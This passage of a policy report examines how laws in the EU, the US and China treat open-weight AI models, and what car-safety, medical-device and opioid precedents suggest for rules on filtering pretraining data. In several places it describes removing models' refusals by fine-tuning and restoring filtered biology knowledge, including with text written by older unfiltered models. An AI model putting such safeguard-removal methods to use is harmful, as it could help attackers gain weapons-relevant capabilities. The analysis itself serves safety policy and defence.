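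Signatories must give the AI Office a report on their safeguards, including the safeguards' limitations and a comparison of the model's risks with and without them. This is close to the evidence an inspector would want about a filtered model, although the public doesn't see it. If a signatory finds the risks unacceptable, the Code's remedies include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. A developer can't recall published weights, so it has to identify any unacceptable risks of an open-weight model in its assessment before release.

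The EU rules have two gaps that matter for filtering. They generally don't cover protein and DNA models, which are not general-purpose models. They also exempt most people who modify a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on their own filtered model used about 0.06% of the original computation. A company could therefore restore what a filter had removed and publish the result while staying far below the limit.

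### The United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, including any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. They must also publish a summary of their assessments when they release a new model. This summary requirement applies to open-weight models because the law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify.

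SB 53 doesn't prescribe any safeguard, but a developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. A company that promised to filter its pretraining data would therefore have a legal reason to do it. Because that duty would come only from the promise, a cautious company has a reason to keep its framework vague.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes some of the information that a filter would remove, because it leaves out anything a model produces that people can find in substantially similar form elsewhere. Most of the virology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used are public, so a developer could argue that a model repeating them creates no catastrophic risk under SB 53. O'Brien no longer finds that kind of argument reassuring, because models can now act on the papers.

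New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, after amendments, closely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. The bill the legislature first passed would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version omits this outcome rule, which was vague.

The Trump administration has set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release, following an executive order of 2 June 2026. SmarterX's *Washington Is Close to Vetting AI Models Before Release* describes a draft that gave the National Security Agency and CAISI up to 30 days to examine each model. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said that the review would focus on cybersecurity and leave out open-weight models.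 Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the White House finalised the framework in August but doesn't plan to publish it.

Tech Brew suggests two reasons for leaving out open weights. The administration wants American companies to publish more of them, and a safety review might achieve little if anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. The second reason applies to a review that tests a model only as its developer built it, but it applies much less to one that removes the model's refusals before measuring what it can do.

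### China

China has no comprehensive AI law. The legislature included one in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

China has a process rule for training data. Its 2023 regulation on generative AI covers services offered to the public in China, and a national standard spells out what providers should do. They should sample each source of training data, reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, and filter the rest with keywords, classifiers and manual checks. The method resembles O'Brien and colleagues' filter, but the standard mainly targets different content, such as subversion, violence, pornography and discrimination. It also applies to services, so it doesn't clearly cover a laboratory that publishes weights without running a public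 service in China.

Given the standard, the leading Chinese developers probably already have staff and software for filtering at scale, so adding a biology classifier would take them less work than starting from nothing. However, the standard provides no evidence that such a classifier would keep dangerous knowledge out of a large model.

In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exporting core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data. It would also ban exporting technology that uses AI to write and alter malicious code, and would require a licence to export AI tools for finding software flaws.

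The draft treats open-weight models leniently. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would not cover technology that is already public. New open-source releases of restricted technology would qualify for an automatic licence that takes almost no time, according to 谢 and 黄's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua. Providing access to a model through a website or programming interface would not count as exporting it.

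Public consultation closed on 15 November. Until final rules take effect, developers must register exports of the listed technologies. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account affiliated with state media as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release by 22 October.

The draft doesn't require a pretraining measure, but its licensing step would give Beijing a way to impose one. Officials who can grant a licence automatically could be told to ask for a record of filtering first. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is showing that it could stop the flow of open models while choosing not to. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that Xi Jinping called for openness in a July speech and then, in his next point, for security and control. Webster thinks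 the government has not yet decided how to balance them.

### Proposals to test before release

The American debate in the summer of 2026 was mostly about bans on Chinese models, and hardly anyone proposed a pretraining requirement. But several of the main positions, if adopted, would affect how attractive pretraining measures are to developers.

Anthropic wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July that the company has never supported a ban on open-weight models and regards those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. His main worry is that authoritarian governments might build more powerful AI than the United States. He proposes testing to address a secondary worry, misuse and poor alignment. For example, he says a capable model might help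 someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. He thinks testing should decide whether open models are riskier than closed ones, and he mentions modular training, the kind of localisation that GRAM uses, as a promising way to make open weights safer.

Such a law, like an outcome rule, would let the developer choose the method. Whether it rewarded pretraining measures would depend on the tests. If testers examined only the model as submitted, refusal training might be enough to pass. If they could fine-tune it on dangerous material, a developer of open weights would need a safeguard that better withstands fine-tuning, and filtering the pretraining data would be the obvious first step. Amodei doesn't specify in his post which kind of test he means.

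The best-known statement on the other side is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Its 25 original signatories include Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined within days and Anthropic did not. The letter argues that open models spread the benefits of AI, keep prices down and save customers from depending on a single supplier. It also argues that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models, and that outside researchers find flaws in open models that a single company would miss.

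The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and prefer protections tied to harms that have already happened. This approach fits open weights badly, because thousands of people may have the model by the time anyone has demonstrated a harm. It is reasonable for products that their makers can repair or withdraw.

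The letter is more compatible with pretraining measures than its tone suggests. It calls for public investment in shared datasets and tools for evaluating models, which could include a filtered dataset for small developers. It also supports rigorous evaluation and adversarial testing. Its main disagreements with Anthropic are over whether testing should be compulsory and whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks wide access may well help attackers more. The answer probably differs between hacking, where a defender can fix a flaw in hours, and biology, where the human body can't be patched like software.

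### Releasing in stages

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, a company that publishes open-weight models, proposes releasing models in stages. A developer would first give a limited group access to a hosted model, then open it to the public under monitoring, and publish the weights last. Before publishing the weights, the developer could also let customers fine-tune the model on its own servers, where it can still watch for misuse and withdraw access. At each stage, the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, also proposes tiers of access instead of a single choice between open and closed.

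Staged release suits a filtered model well. If biologists find during the hosted stage that the model has far more virology knowledge than it should, the developer can keep the weights private, though it may have to retrain. Hosted fine-tuning would also show how quickly ordinary customers restore the filtered knowledge by accident. But once the developer publishes the weights, the only protection left from the earlier stages is the defences people built in the meantime. A laboratory that depends on open publication might also lack a hosted service for the early stages.

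NTIA's 2024 report, *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, listed mandatory staged release among the US government's options, along with licensing and bans on publication. It warned that risks would persist if other countries didn't impose similar limits. It also noted that commenters disagree about whether publishing weights is speech protected by the First Amendment. A rule that blocked publication would be most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, and a safe harbour much less so, because developers could decline it.

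Thinking Machines applied this approach to its own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Before release, it had four outside organisations test Inkling. It also fine-tuned versions of both models to stop refusing, then tested them on weapons and hacking tasks. It concluded that neither model was likely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. Testing the fine-tuned versions is a good check on refusals, but it doesn't measure how well a model resists relearning knowledge filtered from its training data, because the fine-tuning didn't teach the models a subject they were missing.

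The company calls filtering an open research question. It considers early results promising, especially in biology, but warns that a capable model might infer what the filter removed. It also hasn't settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage of release. A legislature that wanted to require staged release would have to settle that first, and its answer would look much like the sample outcome rule.

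### Safe harbours and federal review

The Manhattan Institute proposes giving companies antitrust protection in exchange for regular, independently evaluated open-weight releases. It calls this a "safe harbour", which differs from the protection from liability defined at the start. The institute wants to give developers an alternative to Chinese models that they can plan around. American companies now release open weights when it suits them, partly because they fear that rivals will use the models to copy their methods.

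The proposal doesn't list filtering as a condition, but it could encourage it. A laboratory that promised to publish a model every year and then failed the evaluation would lose its legal protection or have to train another model, so it would want to know early that its models could pass. Keeping dangerous subjects out of the training data, or confining them to modules it could delete before publication, would be a sensible precaution.

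A safe harbour against liability would offer a less certain reward. Mishcon de Reya notes that no precedent settles whether publishing a frontier model that later enables a large attack would count as negligence. Developers will meet a safe harbour's conditions only if they think they might lose such a case. A court ruling against an open-weight developer could therefore do more to persuade developers to use a safe harbour than its terms could.

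MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the federal review should cover open models too. He rejects the objection that reviewing them is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. He replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or copying their abilities into another model, and nobody concludes that closed models need no safeguards.

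This reply only partly succeeds, because a company that has published a model's weights cannot detect hostile fine-tuning and cut off the customer, as a company hosting the model can. Pretraining measures give MacCarthy a better answer, because they leave some protection in place after fine-tuning has removed the model's refusals. His case for including open-weight models would be stronger if he asked the reviewers to test models after tampering.

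He also wants the law to ban models that fail and to require compliance before any model, including a foreign one, can be sold or offered in the United States. That goes well beyond current American law, and it would work only if the government could enforce the ban.

### How far the thresholds reach

The table compares the training computation of several models with the thresholds now in law. The last row is a rough guess for a model of Kimi K3's size, assuming it uses a twentieth of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token and was trained on 30 trillion tokens.

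| Model | Training FLOPs | Above the EU's 10²⁵ | Above California's 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest protein model of Maiwald and colleagues | 5.7 × 10²¹ | No | No |
| O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model | 2.3 × 10²² | No | No |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| A model the size of Kimi K3 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

On these assumptions, the EU's rules for systemic risk would cover one of the strongest open-weight models, but California's law would not. The model would have to train on about 119 trillion tokens to cross California's threshold. Heavy post-training could also bring it above the threshold, because California counts that computation too.

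The EU may change its 10²⁵ threshold. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to 5 to 15 developers. They warn that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, and they want the Commission to update it or to consider capabilities as well. A higher threshold makes sense for closed models well behind the frontier, because their developers can still fix them. It would be riskier for open weights, because a model behind the frontier may still be the best one that anyone can download.

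The AI Office can impose fines for breaches of these duties, but the fines may be hard to collect. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, reports that 97% of Chinese open-source models use permissive licences and 88% are accessible in the EU, but only 12% disclose basic information about their training data. He doubts that the EU can do much about this when a developer has no office in Europe and earns nothing there from its published weights. He compares such developers to Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that has ignored about €100 million in European fines for breaking privacy law.

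He probably overstates when he says DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are entirely beyond the EU's reach. Their developers also sell access to hosted models, which gives regulators some influence over what they publish if they want European customers. Regulators would have almost no influence over a laboratory that only uploads weights.

### Hosting sites and cloud providers

If a government can't reach a developer, it can regulate the companies that distribute and run the developer's models. MacCarthy points out that most people would get a banned model from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls but also argues that policymakers should focus on companies that provide access to models.

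Hosting sites are the easier of these to use for a pretraining rule. A law could require Hugging Face to display a record of filtering and tampering tests with every large model, or to refuse models without one. That would extend a disclosure rule to foreign developers who want to reach the site's users. But someone determined to avoid the rule could still download the same file from a site abroad. As MacCarthy reports, the AI journalist Tony Peng warns that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would mainly stop law-abiding companies and researchers.

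MacCarthy compares this with gun control and with laws against child abuse images, which governments enforce even though some people break them. The comparison works for casual users, because a ban that pushed a model onto obscure sites would put off many of the impulsive amateurs whom filtering might also stop. It works less well for a catastrophic weapon, because a single success could kill thousands of people and an imperfect ban leaves most of the danger in place.

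Cloud providers could do more about the largest models. Few attackers could run Kimi K3 without renting dozens of chips, and a law could make providers check the identity of customers who rent that many. But providers generally don't know which model a customer is running, and an attacker could rent in another country. These checks don't help with a model of 7 billion parameters, which fits on a good gaming computer. A pretraining rule is therefore most needed for small models, which have no second safeguard, but current compute thresholds exclude them.

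### Procurement and export law

A government could also require its agencies and contractors to use only open-weight models with a record of data filtering and an accredited test. It wouldn't need power over foreign companies to do this, and if it were a large enough customer, it might persuade developers to change how they train. But the rule wouldn't restrict which models criminals use, so it would protect the public only if it changed the version that everyone downloads. To prevent a developer from selling a filtered model to the government and publishing an unfiltered one, the contract would have to cover every version the developer releases.

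Export law is a poor tool for this purpose. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would destroy open access by forcing developers to check who their customers are, and would do little about domestic misuse. Mishcon de Reya adds that such controls are harder to enforce on software than on chips, because officials can trace chips, which are scarce and physical, while software can be copied without limit at almost no cost.

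Import controls have a different weakness. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List in 2025, which would have required American companies to get a licence to use their models. The Treasury Secretary has also raised the possibility of sanctions. Amodei, who supports strict controls on chips, opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese models because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

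Sanctions could still serve as a threat. The United States could offer to keep its market open to Chinese models that meet a shared testing standard, as MacCarthy suggests. This would give a Chinese developer a commercial reason to filter, but only if it valued American customers and believed that a compliant model would not be sanctioned for other reasons, such as trade or alleged copying.

### Whether users would switch to unfiltered models

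Opponents of restrictions warn that rules on American open models would send users to Chinese ones. Just Security argues that shutting down open development in the United States would have this effect without slowing China. Users already have reasons to choose Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites Artificial Analysis scores of 47.7 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an American open-weight model released in June, and 53.9 for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese models win mostly on price.

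The warning is persuasive against a ban but weaker against filtering material about biological weapons out of training data. Such a filter costs little to run and hardly changes general ability, so a bank or a software company would not notice that its model knew little about viral genomes. Virologists and some developers who resent any restriction might switch to another model, but most users would have no reason to.

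A filter for hacking would drive away many more people, because it could make a model worse at repairing code as well as at attacking it. A strict outcome rule might drive away the most, because an American developer that failed the test could not publish its model. Its users would then have no filtered American model to stay with, and many would choose an unfiltered one from abroad.

### Models that are already public

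Kimi K3 and hundreds of older models will stay on people's computers whatever a legislature requires of new ones. Filtering a new model's pretraining data therefore limits an attacker only to the extent that the model would otherwise have been more useful than the best unfiltered one already available. For example, OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss was usually only slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, so even a perfect filter would have deprived an attacker of little more than that margin.

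The benefit of a rule would therefore be small at first and grow as old models fell further behind. If every leading developer filtered its pretraining data from 2027 onwards, an attacker in 2030 would have to choose between a capable model with a gap in its knowledge and an unfiltered model three years out of date. If one leading developer kept publishing unfiltered models, the attacker could use those and the rule would achieve little, even if models from that developer's country were a few months behind.

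Older models could also help attackers undo the filtering of newer ones. An attacker could use an unfiltered model to write explanations of the missing subject, then fine-tune the filtered model on them. The explanations would be limited by the older model's knowledge, and nobody has measured how well this would work on a filtered model, but it might save the attacker some of the work of collecting papers. Models already in circulation can explain enough biology to make this worth testing.

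A national rule is therefore much more useful if China adopts a similar one, as Anthropic and MacCarthy both recognise. Amodei says testing must be global to be effective, and thinks cooperation against biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. AsiaOne reports that in September the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The draft export controls reflect some of the same concerns. They target AI that writes malicious code, and 谢 and 黄 report that the biomedical additions include technology related to dangerous microorganisms.

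An agreement would be most promising in biology. The evidence for filtering is strongest there, few paying customers would miss the knowledge, and an engineered virus could spread to any country. Hacking would be much harder to agree on, because both governments have uses for it and developers would lose more by removing that knowledge from their models. Even in biology, each side would want proof that the other's laboratories had filtered their training data, and current methods can't verify that without the developer's cooperation. The two governments could more easily agree on a shared test of finished models, which their institutes could run on any weights that either country's laboratories publish.

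## Precedents from cars, medical devices, opioids and software

Legislatures have regulated the design of cars, medical devices and software for years, and their experience is some of the best evidence on how a rule for AI models might work. If two governments share a test for AI models, it has to give the same result in both countries' laboratories. American carmakers won a court case over a similar problem in 1972, because two crash-test dummies could both meet the official specification and still give very different readings in the same crash.

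In law, a design standard prescribes a feature, such as a seat belt, while a performance standard prescribes a result, such as a limit on the force on a passenger's head in a crash, and lets the maker decide how to achieve it. An outcome rule for AI models would be a performance standard. The sample process rule is closer to a design standard because it specifies filtering as the safety measure.

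### Cars and the imprecise dummy

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 lets the federal government set minimum standards for new cars. Each standard must be practicable, meet the need for safety and be "stated in objective terms". A Senate committee explained that the government would regulate the measurable performance of a braking system but not the details of its design. Manufacturers must certify that their cars comply, and they face substantial penalties if the cars don't.

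In 1967 an early standard, number 208, required only that cars have seat belts. Carmakers installed them, but few people wore them. The Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972) gives usage rates of 20–30% for lap belts and 1–5% for lap and shoulder belts together. Every carmaker could comply with the rule while most passengers got no benefit from it.

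The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) therefore rewrote the standard. From August 1975, new cars would have to protect people who did nothing to protect themselves. Testers would put dummies in a car and drive it into a fixed barrier at 30 miles an hour, head-on and at an angle. They would also hit it from the side at 20 miles an hour and roll it over. Instruments in the dummies would show whether the forces stayed within set limits.

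The standard didn't mention airbags, but the carmakers argued that nothing else could pass, and the court found no evidence to contradict them. A performance standard can therefore work much like a design standard if only one known method meets it. An outcome rule that only filtered models could pass would have the same effect, although developers could switch if someone invented a better method.

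Four carmakers and an importers' association challenged the standard in the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. They argued that the government could require only technology that was already fully developed. The court disagreed because Congress had passed the Act to make the industry develop safer cars. Congress had also rejected the industry's attempt to tie the standards to its pace of innovation. The court added that NHTSA could not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business. Under a similar law, an AI regulator could probably require somewhat more durable safeguards than developers use today. But it would have trouble defending a requirement that models resist both fine-tuning and supplied text, because no known method achieves this.

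The carmakers won their argument about the test dummy. Standard 208 relied on a Society of Automotive Engineers specification that allowed the neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces on the head. The specification also allowed chests that recorded quite different decelerations, and it didn't describe the head precisely enough to keep readings consistent. A car could pass the manufacturer's test and fail the government's because the two used different dummies.

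The society's own subcommittee had warned that the specification described a research tool and should serve only as a guide. NHTSA acknowledged the problem but called the dummy the best available. The agency promised not to penalise carmakers for test failures that it concluded were caused by differences between dummies. The Sixth Circuit called this promise "illusory" because compliance would still depend on officials' judgement.

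The court held that a test is objective if it gives identical results under identical conditions and compliance depends on instrument readings instead of opinions. It struck down the dummy specification and told NHTSA to delay the new requirement until a reasonable time after it had specified a better dummy. NHTSA could prescribe the dummy's design down to the blueprints, because the dummy was a measuring instrument and not a product regulated by the Act. The test's design therefore had to be specified, even though the law could leave the car's design open.

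The court didn't decide whether the dummy accurately predicted injuries to people. A dummy could give the same reading every time and still be a poor model of a human body, just as the biology proxy test could give consistent scores but measure danger poorly.

### What an objective test of a model would require

The sample outcome standard might not count as objective under the court's definition. Under the standard, an accredited laboratory gets $100,000 and chooses how to attack the model. A skilled team might restore knowledge that a weaker team could not, so the same model could fail in one laboratory and pass in another.

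A regulator could make the results more consistent by prescribing the attack's training documents, number of tokens, settings and software. It would also have to require several runs, because fine-tuning involves some randomness. But a developer could then prepare its model for that one attack, while real attackers could use others. Carmakers can also design for a known test, but they don't face attackers who change their methods when one fails. A regulator could use a fixed attack to decide whether a developer had broken the law, and run open-ended attacks separately to learn when to replace it.

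Judge William Miller, who dissented in part, thought "objective" should mean only "measurable". He thought the government could issue the standard before perfecting the test, and could require the industry to help develop a test. He feared that the majority had postponed a life-saving device indefinitely. The sample outcome standard would probably satisfy his definition, because it produces a numerical score. But a developer about to spend $3.4 million on training would have much less idea whether its model would pass. A legislature could prevent a similar dispute by stating how far two laboratories' results may differ.

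A rule's wording can also make it unclear whether it regulates design or performance. One federal rule requires a lap belt to be "designed to remain on the pelvis" in all conditions, including a collision. In *Contini by Contini v. Hyundai Motor Co* (S.D.N.Y. 1995), Hyundai argued that this was a design standard, so the belt's performance in an accident was irrelevant to compliance. It also argued that the rule had no force because it wasn't objective. If a law required models to be "designed to resist tampering", a developer whose model had failed to resist tampering could make the same arguments.

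The Sixth Circuit also sent part of the standard back to NHTSA because of convertibles. The rollover test required the dummy to stay inside the car, so a car with a soft top could never pass. The Act required standards to suit each type of vehicle, and Congress hadn't meant to abolish convertibles. Similarly, a model built for virologists would fail a biology safety test because of the work it was designed to do. But the people most at risk from a convertible's soft top chose to ride in it, while a published virology model could harm people who never chose to use it, so an exemption for such models would be harder to justify, at least if anyone could download them.

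### Delay, detachable belts and lives saved

After the ruling, NHTSA told Senator Warren Magnuson that the dummy had become its main focus. Ford soon returned to the Sixth Circuit to dispute what the decision meant for a later amendment. NHTSA published a new dummy specification in August 1973, but in June 1976 the Department of Transportation (1976) still listed automatic protection as only one of three ways to comply.

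The dummy therefore explains only part of the delay. Another option was an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until people in the front seats fastened their belts. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring it. A filter that removed useful chemistry or coding knowledge could provoke a similar reaction, and legislators might repeal more than the faulty part of the rule.

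Carmakers also found a cheap way to comply with a later version of the standard before it was due to take effect. According to the Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* decision, they had planned to put automatic belts, instead of airbags, in about 99% of new cars. Passengers could have detached most of these belts and left them off. The belts could pass a crash test when attached, much as a model with refusal training can pass a safety test before anyone modifies it. After two decades of trouble with a performance standard, Congress turned to a design standard in a 1991 law that required airbags by name. Airbags became compulsory in new cars in the late 1990s.

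The safety standards as a whole seem to have worked very well. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits them with preventing more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019 alone. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) puts their total cost at about $1 trillion and their benefits at $17.3 trillion, including the value of longer and healthier lives.

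These are the agency's estimates of the effect of its own rules, and they include equipment that carmakers installed voluntarily. Simons and colleagues attribute 63% of the benefits to the legal requirements. A much stricter calculation counts only the required equipment, and only economic losses such as medical bills and missed work:

$$\frac{\$2{,}268\ \text{billion in benefits}}{\$586\ \text{billion in costs}} \approx 3.9.$$

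The standards would still have returned almost four dollars for each dollar spent, so the favourable result doesn't depend on the agency's more generous assumptions.

Seat belts seemed disappointing in 1972, but they went on to save more lives than any other vehicle safety technology. An older NHTSA count estimates that all such technologies saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. The car safety organisation Global NCAP attributes more than 330,000 of these to belts in *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. Belts became far more useful once most people wore them, and filtering might also be worth more in combination with a later safeguard than it is alone. But drivers could be persuaded to wear belts because belts protected them, while attackers have no such reason to leave a filtered model alone.

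Crashes kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, so NHTSA could also tell from the deaths whether a standard had failed. An AI regulator can't wait for enough biological attacks to find out whether a 35% limit on the proxy test was too high.

### Medical devices and the design file

Makers of medical devices face a similar problem on a smaller scale. A manufacturer can't spend ten years testing a pacemaker that should last ten years, and a fault that affects one patient in 50,000 probably won't appear in a trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore regulates how companies design devices as well as how the devices perform.

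The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 authorised the FDA to impose "design controls", a process that manufacturers must follow and document. An FDA study of recalls between 1983 and 1989 had traced about 44% of the underlying quality problems to faulty design. The design controls took effect in June 1997.

The manufacturer of a pump that delivers drugs into a vein, for example, starts by writing down requirements, called design inputs, such as keeping the flow within 5% of the chosen rate and sounding an alarm if the tube is blocked. Engineers turn these into drawings and software, called design outputs. The manufacturer then checks that the outputs meet the inputs, for instance by measuring the flow on a bench. This step is called verification. It must also show that the finished pump meets its users' needs, which is called validation, for instance by having nurses operate it in a realistic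 ward. A pump could pass every bench test but fail validation because tired nurses kept entering the wrong dose. The manufacturer reviews the design at planned stages, records any changes and keeps the evidence in a file for inspectors.

On 2 February 2026, FDA replaced most of the text of its medical device quality rules with an international standard, ISO 13485. According to the agency's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026), the rules now specifically require manufacturers to manage risk, and there is a new inspection process. JD Supra's *Harmony and Me* describes the international requirements as substantially similar to the old ones. The FDA Group's *FDA Issues Technical Amendments to Align Device Regulations With the New QMSR* notes that the "design history file" is now called "design and development files".

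This is a process rule, but unlike the sample rule for AI, it doesn't name a safety measure. It requires the manufacturer to decide what the product must achieve, choose a method and collect evidence that the method worked. An AI version could require a developer to set a target for recovery cost before training, explain why it expected its filter or other method to meet the target, and test the finished model against it. A developer that used localisation instead of filtering could comply.

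Separating verification from validation would also have exposed some of the problems with existing filters. Chen and colleagues' best classifier passed a form of verification on artificial documents, but the filter that used it failed validation when they trained models on the filtered data. The sample process rule has no validation step.

Good records would be useful even if the tests were poor. If outsiders found that a published model contained far too much knowledge of virology, an inspector could use them to find out whether the developer had chosen a weak target, missed a set of papers or added the knowledge during later training. Other developers could then avoid the mistake, which each might otherwise discover only after paying for a full training run.

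Complete records can also be useless, because a company could set itself an easy target, meet it and document this perfectly. It is hard to measure how much design controls have improved devices, because the rule applied to most manufacturers at the same time and left few comparable companies outside it. Besides requiring design controls, the FDA reviews many riskier devices before companies may sell them, and a manufacturer that discovers a fault later can recall the product. An open-weight developer cannot recall a released model, so a process rule would have to prevent faults that recalls can partly correct in devices.

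The FDA's exemptions are a reasonable precedent for rules on small developers. The agency exempts certain types of device from most of its quality rules, but their manufacturers must still keep records of complaints. Companies that make experimental devices for clinical studies must still meet the design requirements, since patients in a study can be hurt too. An AI law could likewise excuse developers of weak models from testing but still require basic records. It could also require research groups to document the design of any capable model they intend to publish.

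The timing is less encouraging. Seven years passed between the 1990 Act and the first design controls, and the international standard that the FDA adopted in 2026 dates from 2016. A quality-management standard may still be good after ten years, but a standard for training language models that old would predate the methods now in use. An AI law that adopted a technical standard by reference would therefore need a quick way to adopt new editions.

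### OxyContin and tamper resistance

The closest precedent for making a published model hard to modify is the reformulation of the painkiller OxyContin. Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin in 1996 as a pill that released a large amount of the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours. People who crushed the pill got the whole dose at once, and many snorted or injected the powder. In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the original and replaced it with a version that contained the same drug but was hard to crush and turned into a gel when wet.

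No law required Purdue to do this. The FDA approved the new version and in 2013 let Purdue describe it on the label as deterring abuse. This was somewhat like a safe harbour, since Purdue chose to meet a standard and received a legal benefit, but the benefit was permission to make a marketing claim, not protection from lawsuits.

FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015) recommends how companies should support a claim that an opioid product deters abuse. Laboratories first try to defeat the pill's protections using tools such as spoons and coffee grinders, heat and cold, and solvents, and record how much effort this takes. Researchers then measure how quickly the drug from a tampered pill enters the bloodstream, and study how appealing it is to people who use opioids recreationally. Once the product is on sale, the company studies whether abuse has fallen.

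Much of this guidance would suit a test of tamper resistance in AI models. The FDA suggests asking people who abuse opioids how they would tamper with a pill, and an AI regulator could consult people who remove safeguards from published models. The guidance also lets testers stop once a simple method works. For example, if they can extract 90% of the drug in ten minutes, they needn't try for thirty. A laboratory testing a model could likewise start with a $1,000 attack and skip more expensive ones if it succeeded.

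The guidance sets no fixed minimum for how well a pill must deter abuse, because the agency expected products to improve. A company compares its pill with an ordinary version or, if a similar abuse-deterrent pill is already on the market, with that one. The standard therefore gets stricter as safeguards improve.

The FDA acknowledged that these technologies had not yet deterred the most common form of abuse, swallowing several pills whole, which requires no tampering. A filtered model has the same weakness when a user pastes the missing papers into the prompt.

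### Less misuse of one drug

After the change, self-reported OxyContin misuse in a national survey fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014, according to Alpert, Powell and Pacula's *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018). The FDA required Purdue to study the new pill's effects. FDA's *Joint Meeting of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2020) lists four such studies for discussion by outside advisers. The table gives their results as reported in Fierce Pharma's *Purdue Pharma's reformulated OxyContin may not curb opioid abuse, FDA panel says*.

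| Source of data | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People being assessed or treated for drug abuse | 66,897 people | Snorting and injecting of OxyContin fell by up to 52% |
| Calls to poison centres | 308,465 calls | Calls about intentional misuse of OxyContin fell by up to 28% |
| People entering methadone clinics or other treatment | 63,528 people | Abuse of OxyContin fell by 27%, by unknown routes |
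| Insurance claims | Not reported | No evidence of fewer overdoses |

The advisers voted 20 to 7 that the new pill had meaningfully reduced snorting and injecting. Only two thought it had reduced opioid abuse overall, and only one thought it had reduced overdoses. The authorities had begun other measures against opioid abuse around 2010, including action against doctors who overprescribed, and these may have caused some of the decline in the table.

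The votes show that a regulator's conclusions can depend heavily on what it measures. An AI regulator could find that hardly anyone had restored the missing knowledge to a filtered model and conclude that the rule was working, even though attackers had switched to another model. To detect this, it would need to study misuse of AI as a whole.

### The shift to heroin

Many people who had misused OxyContin moved to heroin. Alpert and colleagues cite a small survey of 153 OxyContin users, a third of whom had replaced it with other drugs. Of that third, 70% had chosen heroin. Only 3% said they had stopped abusing drugs. Nationally, heroin deaths rose from 1.0 per 100,000 people in 2010 to 3.4 in 2014.

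To test whether the new pill caused the rise, Alpert and colleagues compared states. If the pill was responsible, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Before 2010, heroin deaths had followed almost the same path in states with high and low misuse, but they diverged in the year after the change. For each percentage point by which the new pill reduced OxyContin misuse, there were 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people.

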